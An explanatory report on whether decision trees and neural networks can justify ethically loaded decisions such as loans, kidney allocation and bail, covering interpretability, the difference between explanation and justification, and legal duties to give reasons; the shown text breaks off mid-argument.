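# Can Learned Decision Rules Justify Ethical Decisions? Decision Trees, Neural Networks and the Intelligibility of Large Trees

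## What is a learned decision rule, and when is a choice ethically loaded?

A decision rule is a procedure that turns the recorded facts of a case into a decision. Institutions have long written such rules by hand, for example in lending manuals and eligibility criteria. To make a learned decision rule, someone gathers past cases, records the same facts about each one (its features) and attaches an answer (its label). A computer then searches for a procedure that leads from the features to the labels, and the institution applies that procedure to new cases.

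Learned rules come in several forms. A decision tree is a set of questions about a case, where each answer leads to another question or to a decision. A neural network is a function made of many weighted sums, and its weights hold what it has learned.

Researchers turned to machine learning partly because experts could not dictate their own rules. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, wrote that interviewing a specialist usually yielded a few rules per working day, while a complex task might need hundreds or thousands. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, reported from his Edinburgh laboratory that as a skill grew more complex, experts became unable to state their rules surprisingly early, although they routinely taught apprentices by example. Lenders were already using neural networks to vet applicants when Dix (1991), in *Human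 Issues in the use of Pattern Recognition Techniques*, asked what the practice meant for clerks and clients. Whether a learned rule can justify a decision is a further question. To justify a decision is to show that it was right or permissible, not just to explain what produced it. The question matters most when the decision has important consequences for somebody.

### Loans, kidneys and release from custody

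In this report, a choice is ethically loaded when it distributes serious benefits or harms among people and can be judged right or wrong as well as correct or incorrect. Many classification tasks are not ethically loaded. Quinlan first developed his tree-learning program, ID3, to determine whether the knight's side in a chess endgame of king and rook against king and knight must lose within a set number of moves. An incorrect answer to that problem gives nobody grounds for moral complaint.

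A loan decision is different. Dix compares an applicant who has a secure, well-paid job and a history of bad debt with one who is poor, often out of work and has an exemplary record. He is inclined to trust the second, but doubts that any crude points system could weigh such cases. He also describes how some British credit companies blacklisted an address once its occupier had defaulted, so that later occupiers could be refused credit. The practice caused public controversy and was officially condemned. Yet it may well have been a sound way to predict default, since an application from a defaulter's address might often come from the original defaulter under another name. Dix calls a decision of this sort "logically right" but denies that this makes it ethically right. A new tenant who has never owed anyone anything can be refused credit because of a pattern that holds in general but not for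 them.

When one patient receives a donor kidney, another goes on waiting, and there may be no later fact that could show the decision was correct. Allocation policies try to get the most benefit from each transplant while reducing racial and socioeconomic disparities, as Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, and those aims can conflict. Even if a hospital records how long the recipient survived, it cannot determine from that how much survival ought to count against fairness to the people further down the list.

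Deciding whether to release someone before trial puts that person's liberty at stake. In January 2021, police in California arrested Gerald Kowalczyk, who was disabled and homeless, after he tried to buy food with a credit card he had found. A judge set bail at $75,000, and Kowalczyk spent six months in jail before pleading guilty to minor charges, according to Davis Vanguard's *California Supreme Court Decision Strengthens Case against Money Bail, Advocates Say* (2026), which follows an account by the Prison Policy Initiative, a critic of money bail. In April 2026 the state's supreme court held the detention unconstitutional. It reportedly reasoned that unaffordable bail amounts to detention, which the state constitution allows only in limited circumstances and with strict procedural protection. So the detention would have been unlawful even if someone had correctly predicted that he would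 miss his court date. The case did not involve an algorithm, but Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that courts already use computed predictions of reoffending in deciding whom to release, and that accuracy scores offer little assurance that the resulting decisions are acceptable.

In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan argue that when the stakes are high enough, respect for the people affected obliges the decision maker to justify the decision scheme itself. They imagine a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers, applying the rule with perfect consistency but having no reason for it. They also argue that the chance of trying another lender or employer does little to reduce the obligation to justify a scheme.

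### What the labels record

A learning program needs a source of answers, or labels, which Michie calls an oracle. In his example, Helmut Braun, a student at the University of Illinois, built two versions of a system for forecasting the Dow-Jones index a fortnight ahead. One took its labels from a professional's archived forecasts, and the other from what the index actually did. Michie expected the version based on real events to forecast better. For ethically loaded choices, a label can also record what somebody thinks ought to happen.

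Outcome labels record events, such as whether a borrower repaid or a defendant returned to court. They have gaps, even though they seem the most objective choice, because the institution's earlier decisions determined which outcomes could be observed. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that nobody can observe whether a defendant would have returned if the judge denied bail, or whether an applicant would have defaulted on a loan the bank never made. This is known as the selective labels problem, and it affects both how a rule is learned and how it is evaluated. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites findings that testing credit algorithms on approved applicants systematically misrepresents their accuracy on everyone who applies.

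An outcome label may also be a proxy for something else. Developers use arrests in police records as a proxy for crimes, although many crimes lead to no arrest and officers choose whom to arrest. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses separate symbols for the outcome that a decision is about and its proxy in the data, and treats past human decisions as a possible influence on both.

Decision labels record what an official did, such as approving, refusing or detaining someone. A rule that fits these labels well imitates the officials, including their habits. Davis Vanguard's *Research Finds Judges’ Professional Backgrounds Linked to Higher Bail and Detention Decisions* (2026) summarises a peer-reviewed study by Oded Oren and Chad Topaz of nearly 70,000 arraignments in New York City between 2020 and mid-2023. Judges who had been prosecutors or police officers were 3.9% more likely to order detention.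 This difference among judges is modest, but the detention labels don't separate it from differences among defendants.

Not every rule learned from a biased record repeats the bias. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) finds that a rule does repeat it when the program learns to predict the human decision, or when its makers assume a zero outcome for everyone the humans turned down. Training on observed outcomes can have the opposite effect. If a lender approved only the strongest applicants from some group, the group's repayment record among approved loans will look unusually good, and a rule learned from that record may favour the group the lender held back.

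Verdict labels record moral judgments. Researchers show people pairs of hypothetical patients, ask who should get the kidney, and train a model on the replies. The method assumes that each person has a stable ordering of the patients that the model can recover. Keswani and colleagues tested this assumption by interviewing twenty members of the American public at length. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six said they lacked confidence in their judgments. Ten treated a feature non-linearly, for example by applying a threshold, which a simple weighted score of the raw facts cannot represent. Twenty interviews are too few to estimate reliably how common these habits are in the population, but they show that a verdict label can record the judgment of someone who is still making up their mind.

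A developer also cannot safely derive verdicts from facts alone. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote four simple codes, among them a dress code and a policy on dogs in apartment buildings, each forbidding three plain features. One group of online workers said whether the features were present in an image or text, without seeing the rule. A second group saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. Each setting had 2,000 items and twenty answers per item from each group. The groups should have agreed if a violation were just the presence of a forbidden feature. Instead, the share of workers whose answers implied a violation differed by about 10 percentage points on average for clothing and online comments, and by about 20 for school meals and dogs. The workers who saw the rule were generally more lenient, and models trained on the factual labels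 accordingly found too many violations in all four settings. The rules were invented and the workers' answers had no consequences, so it is unknown whether the gap would be wider or narrower in a bail hearing.

### Training, testing and accuracy

Training is the search for a rule that fits the labelled cases. A program could fit them simply by memorising the list, so the usual check is to hold back some labelled cases from training, called test cases, and try the finished rule on them. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the rule's answer matches the label, and the accuracy that matters is accuracy on the test cases.

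Michie gives an early example from the 1970s. Researchers in Illinois trained a program on 307 diseased soybean plants, each with 35 recorded properties and a confirmed diagnosis from a list of nineteen diseases. They also interviewed a plant pathologist, Barry Jacobsen, and wrote down his rules. Jacobsen's rules were right for 83% of 376 new plants, and for 93% after he worked hard to improve them. The learned rules got one plant wrong, and Jacobsen adopted them as his own reference material.

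The meaning of an accuracy score depends on what the labels record. The soybean labels were confirmed diagnoses, so a match meant that the rule had identified the disease. If they had been a tired inspector's snap judgments, a score of 99% would have meant that the rule almost always reproduced those judgments. For a lending rule, the same score could mean that it predicts default, matches past loan officers' decisions, or matches a panel's judgments about who deserves credit.

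### Growing a tree from eight loan applications

An invented example shows how a program builds a tree. A lender has recorded three features for each of eight past applications: whether the address is on a list of defaulters' addresses, whether the applicant is in arrears on an existing debt, and whether the applicant has a steady income. The labels are the past decisions on these applications.

| Applicant | Address on defaulters' list | In arrears | Steady income | Decision |
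|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | yes | no | yes | approved |
| A2 | no | yes | no | approved |
| A3 | no | no | yes | approved |
| A4 | no | no | yes | approved |
| R1 | yes | yes | yes | refused |
| R2 | yes | yes | yes | refused |
| R3 | yes | yes | no | refused |
| R4 | yes | no | no | refused |

ID3 has to choose which question to put first. It looks for the one that leaves the least uncertainty about the label, and measures uncertainty by entropy, a quantity from information theory. For a group with $p$ approved and $n$ refused cases, the entropy in bits is

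$$I(p,n) = -\frac{p}{p+n}\log_2\frac{p}{p+n} - \frac{n}{p+n}\log_2\frac{n}{p+n}.$$

A group split evenly between two labels has an entropy of 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and a group with a single label has an entropy of 0. A question splits the group into smaller ones. Its information gain is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy of the smaller groups, weighted by their size.

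Four of the eight applicants were approved and four were refused, so the entropy at the start is 1 bit. The three applicants with unlisted addresses were all approved, which leaves no uncertainty about them. The five with listed addresses include one approval and four refusals, and $I(1,4)$ is 0.722 bits. The weighted average entropy after the address question is 5/8 × 0.722, or 0.451 bits, so the gain is 0.549 bits. The arrears question produces two groups of four, each split three to one with an entropy of 0.811 bits, so it gains 0.189 bits. The steady income question gains only 0.049 bits, so the address question comes first by a wide margin.

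The program now repeats the procedure inside each group. The unlisted group needs no further question and becomes a leaf, an end point where the decision stands. Among the five listed applicants, arrears gains 0.322 bits and income 0.171, so arrears comes next. All three listed applicants in arrears were refused. That leaves A1 and R4, and income separates them. Call the result tree A:

- Is the address on the defaulters' list?
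  - No: approve (A2, A3, A4).
  - Yes: is the applicant in arrears?
    - Yes: refuse (R1, R2, R3).
    - No: does the applicant have a steady income?
      - Yes: approve (A1).
      - No: refuse (R4).

For a large collection of cases, ID3 adds an outer loop. It grows a tree from a random sample of the cases, tests it on the rest, adds some of the misclassified cases to the sample, and grows a new tree.

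Tree A reproduces all eight decisions, and its first question applies the blacklisting practice that Dix reported. Nothing in the arithmetic could have prevented this, because the formula scores each column by how cleanly it sorts the labels. It treats a previous tenant's debts the same way it treats a cloudy sky in Quinlan's illustration, which sorts fourteen Saturday mornings by their weather.

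If the lender deleted the address column, A2 and R3 would have identical records, in arrears and without a steady income, but opposite labels, so no rule could classify both correctly. Quinlan calls features that leave such a conflict inadequate for the training set. The best possible accuracy on these applicants would fall to seven out of eight.

Tree A is also not the only tree that fits. Another tree checks for arrears first. If the applicant is in arrears, it checks the address and refuses those on the list; if not, it checks income and refuses those without a steady one. Like tree A, it needs three questions and gets all eight applicants right. The two trees disagree about a person who is not among the eight, with an unlisted address, no arrears and no steady income. Tree A approves that person and the other tree refuses. Quinlan remarks that there are usually many correct trees for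 a training set, and recommends the simpler of any two because it is more likely to have captured a real pattern, but these two are equally simple. Information gain favours tree A, though an applicant might reasonably consider that a weak basis for a loan decision.

### The same applicants in a neural network

A neural network works on numbers, so write 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let $L$ stand for a listed address, $D$ for arrears and $S$ for steady income. The network below has two intermediate units. Each adds up its inputs, multiplied by weights, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

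$$u = \max(0,\; L + D - S), \qquad v = \max(0,\; D - L).$$

A last weighted sum combines $u$ and $v$ into a score, $0.5 - u + v$, and the lender approves any applicant who scores above the threshold of zero. R1 has a 1 in every column, which makes $u$ 1 and $v$ 0. The score is therefore −0.5, and the lender refuses R1. For A2, $u$ and $v$ are both 1, so the score is 0.5 and the lender approves. All four approved applicants score 0.5. Among those refused, R1, R2 and R4 score −0.5, and R3 scores −1.5. The network matches all eight labels, and it agrees with tree A on the two combinations of features that none of the eight applicants has.

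These weights were picked by hand to keep the arithmetic easy. In training, a program starts with arbitrary weights, then repeatedly compares the scores with the labels and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The resulting weights are long decimals, and a network of practical size has far more weights than this one.

The weights are hard to read as reasons for or against a loan. Arrears have a weight of +1 in both $u$, which lowers the score, and $v$, which raises it, so their effect depends on the applicant's other features. If A1 fell into arrears, the score would drop from 0.5 to −0.5 and the loan would be refused. If A3 fell into arrears, the score would rise from 0.5 to 1.5, although no lender believes that missed payments make a customer safer. Training did not correct this because no past applicant had an unlisted address, arrears and a steady income,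 and it does no harm as long as only the yes-or-no decision matters. But no single number in the network represents how arrears affect the score, and the unit $u$ (listed address plus arrears minus income) doesn't match any concept a loan officer would recognise.

Dix says of neural networks in general that what they do with information is "spread between weights in the network", which makes them very difficult to audit. He also says that nobody could have attacked address blacklisting if a neural network had been doing it. That is too strong for a network this small. Anyone with permission to run it could discover that changing R4's address entry from 1 to 0 turns the refusal into an approval. But they would have to suspect the address first, whereas the first line of tree A shows that the address is used.

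### Three senses of interpretability

Interpretability is, roughly, the degree to which a person can understand how a system reaches its decisions. Lipton warns against concluding that trees are interpretable and networks are not, because the term covers several properties that do not always occur together. Under the heading of transparency, he separates three things a person might want to understand.

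A model has *simulatability* if a person can take its inputs and work through every calculation in the whole model to the answer in reasonable time. Tree A easily meets this test, and so does the little network, which needs only three lines of arithmetic. Simulatability depends far more on a model's size than on its type, and Lipton concludes that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network. He adds that a tree may be enormous while the path any one case follows through it stays short, so a person might be able to check a single decision by hand without being able to survey the whole rule. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses the criterion. It counts standard decision trees as simulatable only after capping their depth, and also tests a method that searches for provably minimal trees.

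*Decomposability* means that each input, weight and calculation should have an intuitive meaning of its own. Here the tree and the network do differ, because every question in tree A is an English sentence and $u$ is not. The property depends on the features as much as on the model, because a tree whose questions refer to anonymous or heavily processed columns loses it. A part that is easy to understand can still mislead. In Lipton's example, a model predicts flu by adding up weighted features, and the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the data also record old age, infancy and weakened immunity. Someone who read the positive weight on its own might think the vaccine caused the disease.

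*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning procedure. For linear models, which consist of one weighted sum, one can prove that training settles on a unique solution. Deep networks have no such guarantee, and *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) names the lack of a unique solution as a cause of their opacity. In the example of the eight applicants, a single sum, $1.5 - 2L - D + S$, with the same threshold of zero, gives the same decisions as the two-unit network for every possible applicant, but in the single sum arrears always lower the score. Models can therefore make identical decisions through quite different internal calculations, and the design of the network and the course of its training determine which one a lender gets.

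Trees do better on this count, though less well than one might expect. Anyone can recompute an information gain. But ID3 picks one question at a time and never revisits a choice, and Quinlan concedes that it may miss better trees. Dix adds that a user may not know why the program produced one tree when others fit the examples equally well.

Lipton points out that people have none of these three properties, which makes it awkward to hold a machine to a standard that the loan officer never met. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reply that the machine should be compared with a bureaucracy rather than an individual, since lending and admissions decisions are usually made by bureaucracies. Bureaucracies have to give reasons and hear challenges precisely because the individuals inside them are inscrutable and prone to error, and the same duties apply to a rule that takes over their work.

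## What must a justification contain that an explanation does not?

Dix imagines a lender that refuses a customer credit and then reads off the path his case took through its decision tree. The lender refused him because he is $200 overdrawn and his birthday falls on a Tuesday. Even if this is true, the customer has an explanation but no justification, because nothing he has heard shows that the refusal was right or even permissible. Dix says the path does not help anyone understand why a birthday should matter, though he thinks it could be useful to someone who suspects discrimination.

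The overdraft seems a better reason than the Tuesday birthday, but only because most people can fill in what the trace leaves out. They assume that someone who has already spent more than he has is less likely to repay, and that a lender may fairly take this into account. They make no similar assumptions about a Tuesday birthday.

Some developers of advice-giving programs had wanted more than a trace from the start. Michie wrote that an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice, must offer "explanations and justifications of its decisions on demand", and he called this the key clause in the customer's specification. A program that decided well but could not explain itself in terms an expert could relate to might be very valuable, he wrote, but he put it in another category of software. Yet his example of how a program might answer a user's query was to display the sequence of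 rules behind the advice, a standard that the lender's line about the birthday would meet. He admitted that this approach was somewhat trivial, if effective.

### XPLAIN and the knowledge behind a rule

In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout (1981) found that doctors using one of these programs wanted more than the sequence of rules. The program, MIT's Digitalis Therapy Advisor, recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. In the spring of 1979, medical students and fellows ran it and asked questions aloud. One asked why the dose should be temporarily reduced. Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug.

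The program could translate its own code into English. For instance, it would report that it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 if the patient's blood calcium was above 10, along with some bookkeeping steps that meant nothing to a doctor. A doctor could use this report to confirm that the program had followed its procedure, but not to learn why high calcium requires a lower dose of digitalis. Swartout pointed out that programmers need to know the reason to write the program, but the program can run without that knowledge.

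His solution, XPLAIN, was to have a computer write the advisor and keep a record of why each step was there. The writing program drew on two stores of knowledge:

- The domain model held causal facts. High calcium and low potassium each make it more likely that some other part of the heart will take over from its natural pacemaker. Digitalis has the same effect, and the result can be ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat.
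- The domain principles said what to do about such facts. One of them said, roughly, that if a finding makes a drug's harmful effects worse, the program should check for that finding and lower the dose when it is present.

The writing program searched the causal facts for anything that fitted the principle. It found high calcium and low potassium, wrote a step for each, and recorded which principle and facts each step came from. When a doctor asked why the advisor needed the potassium level, Swartout's system could look up this record and translate it into English. The answer was that low potassium and digitalis both increase the risk of fibrillation, so the advisor reduces the dose if potassium is low.

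This answer is a short argument containing an aim (to avoid poisoning the patient), some causal facts, and a principle that leads from those facts to an action. The overdrawn customer received none of these, only two facts about himself and the decision that followed.

A program that learns from examples leaves no such record. In the tree grown from eight loan applications, the address question comes first because it has the highest information gain. This fully explains why the question is there, but it gives a new tenant no reason to accept being refused a loan because of a previous tenant's debts. People have to supply the missing premises, which are often harder to agree on than in Swartout's example, where everybody involved in prescribing digitalis wants to avoid poisoning the patient. A domain principle for allocating kidneys would have to settle the conflict between survival and fairness,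 and XPLAIN could only have repeated the answer its makers had given it.

### The reasons that moved the system

Philosophers distinguish the reasons that moved someone to act from the reasons that count in favour of the act. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, describes a parole officer who has an undisclosed association with a prisoner and stands to benefit from lenient treatment. If the prisoner is in fact unlikely to reoffend, there are good reasons for release, but they are not the officer's reasons. Conversely, a clerk may act on a respectable reason and still make a mistake, for example by refusing a loan because of a default on the applicant's file that belongs to someone with the same name.

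Dix has some sympathy for justifying a system's decision with good reasons found afterwards, even if they are not the reasons that produced it. He says that people's accounts of their own decisions rarely explain their behaviour fully, but that giving such accounts helps to catch badly flawed intuitions. Mathematicians also discover results by processes that nobody understands well, and then prove them. He welcomed a design by two contemporaries in which a neural network guided an expert system. The expert system's ordinary explanation facilities could then reconstruct why the decision was a good one.

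A proof establishes a theorem however the mathematician arrived at it, but a loan refusal has no equivalent of a proof. Something can be said against almost any applicant, so a lender that can look for reasons after deciding will usually find some. Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, makes a related observation about discrimination. Statistics can reveal that a system treats a whole group worse, but a single discriminatory decision is harder to confirm because there is often a plausible argument for it.

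Zerilli argues that people can often judge a decision without knowing much about the mechanism that produced it. To judge a council's ban on tall buildings, for example, they don't need scans of the councillors' brains, only the two or three considerations behind the majority's vote, such as a belief that the ban is necessary to protect local recreation areas and a wish to protect them. Zerilli thinks machines that take over official roles from humans should, as a starting point, be held to the same standard. In many cases, an explanation is adequate if it is brief enough for the affected person to understand, typically because it describes the system as if it had beliefs and aims, and if it allows reliable predictions of what the system would do with other inputs.

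He calls these "justifying explanations", but he means only that they are offered as justifications. Somebody who knows the standards of prudent lending or fair sentencing still has to decide whether the reasons are good. The trace with the birthday could qualify by his criteria, since it is short and lets us predict what will happen to the next overdrawn customer born on a Tuesday, yet it also gives a critic enough grounds to reject the decision.

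### Rules that cannot be read and rules that make no sense

The birthday rule is easy to read, so making it simpler would not help. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue that calls for explanation have treated two different problems as one. A model is *inscrutable* when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that nobody can work through them. It is *nonintuitive* when people can see which statistical relationship it relies on but cannot make sense of why that relationship exists. As an example, they quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who foresaw marketers choosing which style of shoe to advertise to people based on the fruit those people eat for breakfast. A usable description of the rules addresses inscrutability, but a nonintuitive model requires an account of why the rules are what they are.

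Selbst and Barocas say that people usually move from an explanation to a verdict by intuition, without noticing. This works in obvious cases. Zerilli imagines a tool that labels someone a high criminal risk because he is Hispanic and has a sibling with a conviction for union picketing, which we can object to without further study. Intuition helps much less when a pattern is only strange. Finding such patterns is part of the reason for using machine learning, so banning everything nonintuitive would lose some of its benefit. Insisting on causes instead of correlations would not help much either, because the causes of human behaviour can be just as strange.

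The birthday pattern may be an accident. If a program tries twenty irrelevant features, and each has an independent 5% chance of looking useful by luck, the chance that at least one will look useful is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Test cases should expose most such accidents. The problem is harder if customers born on a Tuesday keep defaulting more often in new data and nobody can find out why.

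In such situations, Selbst and Barocas recommend looking at how the developers made the model. Documents can show which alternatives they considered, what constraints they worked under, and whether they took care. If the lender noticed the birthday question, checked its records for errors and wrote down why it kept the question, its conduct is easier to defend than if nobody had looked. The customer could still object that he is being penalized for something he cannot change and that nobody can connect with repaying a loan.

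### The decision, the rule and the institution

A prisoner who receives a high risk score at a parole hearing can ask how the system arrived at his score, or how it weighs the answers to its questionnaire in general. Walmsley separates these questions because one may be answerable when the other is not. Someone who knows the whole rule and the prisoner's answers can work out his score. But even without a full account of the system, it may be possible to say that he scored very highly on a few important measures. Some ethical questions, such as whether a postcode should count at all, concern the rule rather than any particular score.

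Justification has these levels too. A clerk who refuses applicant R4 can justify the refusal by pointing out that the tree sends everyone with a listed address, no arrears and no steady income to a refusal. This shows that the clerk applied the rule correctly, but nothing more if the lender should not be using the address list. At the level above the rule, the institution needs the authority to make the decision at all, which was the problem in the Kowalczyk bail case.

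Michele Loi, Andrea Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò, in *Transparency as Design Publicity* (2020), base justification mainly on the rule and its design. They think that explanations of single decisions, such as a statement of what would have changed the outcome, can mislead the public about what matters morally in a model. They want the institution to publish the system's goal, a measure of how far the system achieves it, and the evidence for that measure. This provides what they call an impersonal justification. They borrow from John Rawls's account of procedural justice, on which a fair procedure can make its results fair. They argue that if a model serves justifiable goals to a justifiable degree, and the institution applies it consistently, all the resulting decisions are justified, including those based on wrong predictions.

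This is a good answer to an applicant whose only complaint is that the lender guessed wrong, since every lender will sometimes refuse people who would have repaid. It is a weaker answer to the new tenant, because the lender could announce that it aims to predict default and publish excellent test results without anyone learning about the address list. Loi and colleagues allow fairness to be one of the published goals, but somebody has to know about the address before adding a goal that excludes it. Their argument also assumes that the errors are unavoidable, but the lender could avoid some of them by listening to the applicant.

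### Four conditions

A justification of an ethically loaded decision therefore has to deal with both the decision and the rule behind it. It should meet four conditions:

1. The stated reasons really drove the decision.
2. Those reasons are relevant to the decision and permissible to use.
3. The institution treats like cases alike.
4. The affected person can contest the decision and the reasons for it.

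Requiring the actual reasons rules out excuses found afterwards. XPLAIN's principles supplied relevance and permissibility, which the birthday trace lacked. Like cases must be treated alike because reasons are general. If an overdraft justifies refusing one customer, it counts equally against the next. The right to contest is needed because institutions get facts and standards wrong, and the person affected may be the only one who knows. All four requirements assume that the institution has the authority to decide, and each has difficult cases.

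A recidivism model might use criminal history and age, both correlated with race, without having access to race itself. A second program, built to explain the model, might then report that a prisoner received a high score because of his race. Zerilli concedes that this explanation is somewhat misleading, because it names a feature the model never used. He still thinks it valuable as long as it predicts the scores accurately, since it reflects a real connection between race and the features the model does use. But it fails as a statement of reasons to the prisoner. His lawyer would prepare to argue about race, and the state would truthfully reply that the model contains no such feature. The prisoner should be told that his record and age produced the score, while the correlation with race belongs in an assessment of the rule. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait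 and Switch'*, are harsher about such explanations. They call explainable AI "fool's gold" and prefer models that are interpretable in themselves, even if these are sometimes less accurate.

The actual reasons for a decision include the goal the system was trained to serve. The institution sets that goal when it chooses the labels, so it can have ulterior motives even if the machine has none. Zerilli says that a machine, unlike the parole officer, has no such motives, which is reasonable for the classifiers he discusses. Dix observes that a slow payer who eventually pays with interest may be more profitable than a good payer. A lender could therefore train its system on profit and refuse a prompt payer whose business is worth little. If it told her that the system assesses whether applicants will repay, it would be giving a false reason, even if it listed every feature correctly. A tree's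 path can also mislead by including questions whose answers made no difference.

A feature can be relevant to the label without being relevant to the decision, which makes relevance hard to establish. Zerilli cites a well-known medical example in which a system predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover, probably because doctors treat them more aggressively. "You have asthma, so your risk is low" would be a readable and accurate report of the pattern. But if a hospital used it to send asthmatic patients home, they would lose the treatment that had made the prediction true. A justification must therefore give a reason that supports the action the institution is about to take, and a correlation with past outcomes does not guarantee this.

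Whether a decision may rely on a feature is a separate question. Dix discusses an employer whose system finds that a candidate's sex predicts scientific training, at a time when British schools had taught girls less science. The employer can instead ask for details of the candidate's education. But Dix then supposes that sex still predicts performance after every such correction, and says that society has decided against using it anyway. He also warns that withholding sex from the system is not enough, because the system may use something closely related to it. British courts were already hearing cases of indirect discrimination on such grounds. The percentage of correct predictions would not reveal that an employer must not use sex, even if it is predictive, or that asthma, a permissible feature, supported the wrong action.

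A computer applying a fixed rule gives the same answer whenever the recorded features are the same, but this does not guarantee that like cases are treated alike. The coach who picks runners by the colour of their sneakers is consistent in this sense. If one overdrawn customer was born on a Tuesday and another on a Wednesday, their records differ, so the lender can treat them differently without breaking its rule. Whether they are like cases depends on which differences are relevant and permissible, so this condition cannot be checked without the previous one.

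Two trees fitted the eight loan applications equally well. Suppose that in March the lender uses the tree that begins with the address, and that retraining in April produces the one that begins with arrears. An applicant with an unlisted address, no arrears and no steady income applies in March and gets a loan. Her neighbour applies in April with the same record, and the lender refuses him because he has no steady income. That is the actual reason, and it is relevant and permissible. But the lender did not hold it against her in March, and it cannot point to anything it has learned since about people without a steady income. Institutions may change their rules, but applicants can expect a reason for the change, and it is not enough that retraining happened to produce a different tree.

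Walmsley argues that a person can challenge a decision as wrong or unfair without knowing how the system reached it. He tentatively proposes that being able to challenge a decision could substitute for an explanation where nobody can explain the system. His main case is COMPAS, a commercial system that several American states have used to score the risk that a defendant or prisoner will reoffend. The company that sells it treats its calculations as trade secrets, and some defendants could not cross-examine the system as they would a human witness. Walmsley wants a judge or jury to treat the score as one piece of evidence that the defence can answer.

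That would be an improvement, but an example from Dix shows its limits. A clerk tells an applicant that he was refused because he was once $500 in arrears on his mortgage. He replies that the mortgage company was sending all its letters to the wrong address at the time. Without the clerk's answer, he could have said that the refusal was unfair and that he was a reliable borrower, but he would have had no reason to mention the letters. People can dispute a decision without knowing its grounds, but they usually need to know the grounds to correct them.

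Walmsley also suggests that developers could feed successful challenges back into a system as error signals. This may help people affected by later decisions, but the person who brought the challenge needs someone with the power to change the decision already made, which is why Dix recommends referral to a human authority.

### Legal duties to give reasons

The law already requires some institutions to give reasons for automated decisions. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If an institution makes such a decision in connection with a contract, or with the person's explicit consent, that person can obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".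 The regulation expressly mentions a right to an explanation of the decision reached only in a recital, which is part of its non-binding preamble. Walmsley quotes this passage.

The EU Court of Justice clarified Article 15 in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, but the company might meet the requirement by telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If the company claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to submit the information to the authority or court, which would weigh both sides' interests.

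This is a right to an explanation. The court insisted that the explanation describe what was actually applied, which matches the condition about actual reasons, and it connected the explanation with the right to contest the decision. But a company could meet the duty by accurately stating that a different birthday would have led to approval. Whether it may use birthdays depends on other rules, such as those against discrimination and the GDPR's requirement of fair processing.

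Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also creates a duty to explain. It covers decisions that an institution bases on output from certain high-risk systems, including many used for credit scoring, even if a human makes the final decision. A person who believes that such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. But it depends on the Act's category of high-risk systems, and the Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for listed uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. The right may therefore have little practical effect before then.

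American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a refused applicant is entitled to an adverse-action notice with the specific principal reasons. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also lets the applicant obtain the report and dispute errors in it.

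| Legal duty | What the person can learn | What the person can contest |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | The decision, with human intervention |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Nothing under this article itself |
| US adverse-action notices | The specific principal reasons for refusal | Errors in a credit report |

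The official commentary on Regulation B comes close to Dix's example. A lender that uses a scoring system must disclose the actual reasons for a refusal, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Selbst and Barocas conclude that the American credit laws and the GDPR deal almost entirely with inscrutable decisions, and that compliance may not help anyone judge whether the basis for a decision is defensible. An American lender could meet its duty to give reasons by citing only the customer's Tuesday birthday.

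## Is high accuracy enough to justify a decision?

Suppose the lender with the birthday rule tests its system on thousands of new customers, and the system predicts default better than any loan officer, partly because of the birthday question. Instead of giving reasons for the rule, the lender might argue that this record is all the justification anyone needs, since patients take medicines that work without knowing the chemistry.

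### The argument from medicine

This comparison is the basis of a well-known defence of opaque systems, which runs as follows:

1. A doctor may prescribe a treatment whose mechanism nobody understands, provided that good trials have shown that it works.
2. The evidence of results is what makes this permissible, since there is no understanding to rely on.
3. Researchers can test an opaque decision system as rigorously as a treatment.
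4. An institution may therefore rely on an opaque system that has passed such tests.

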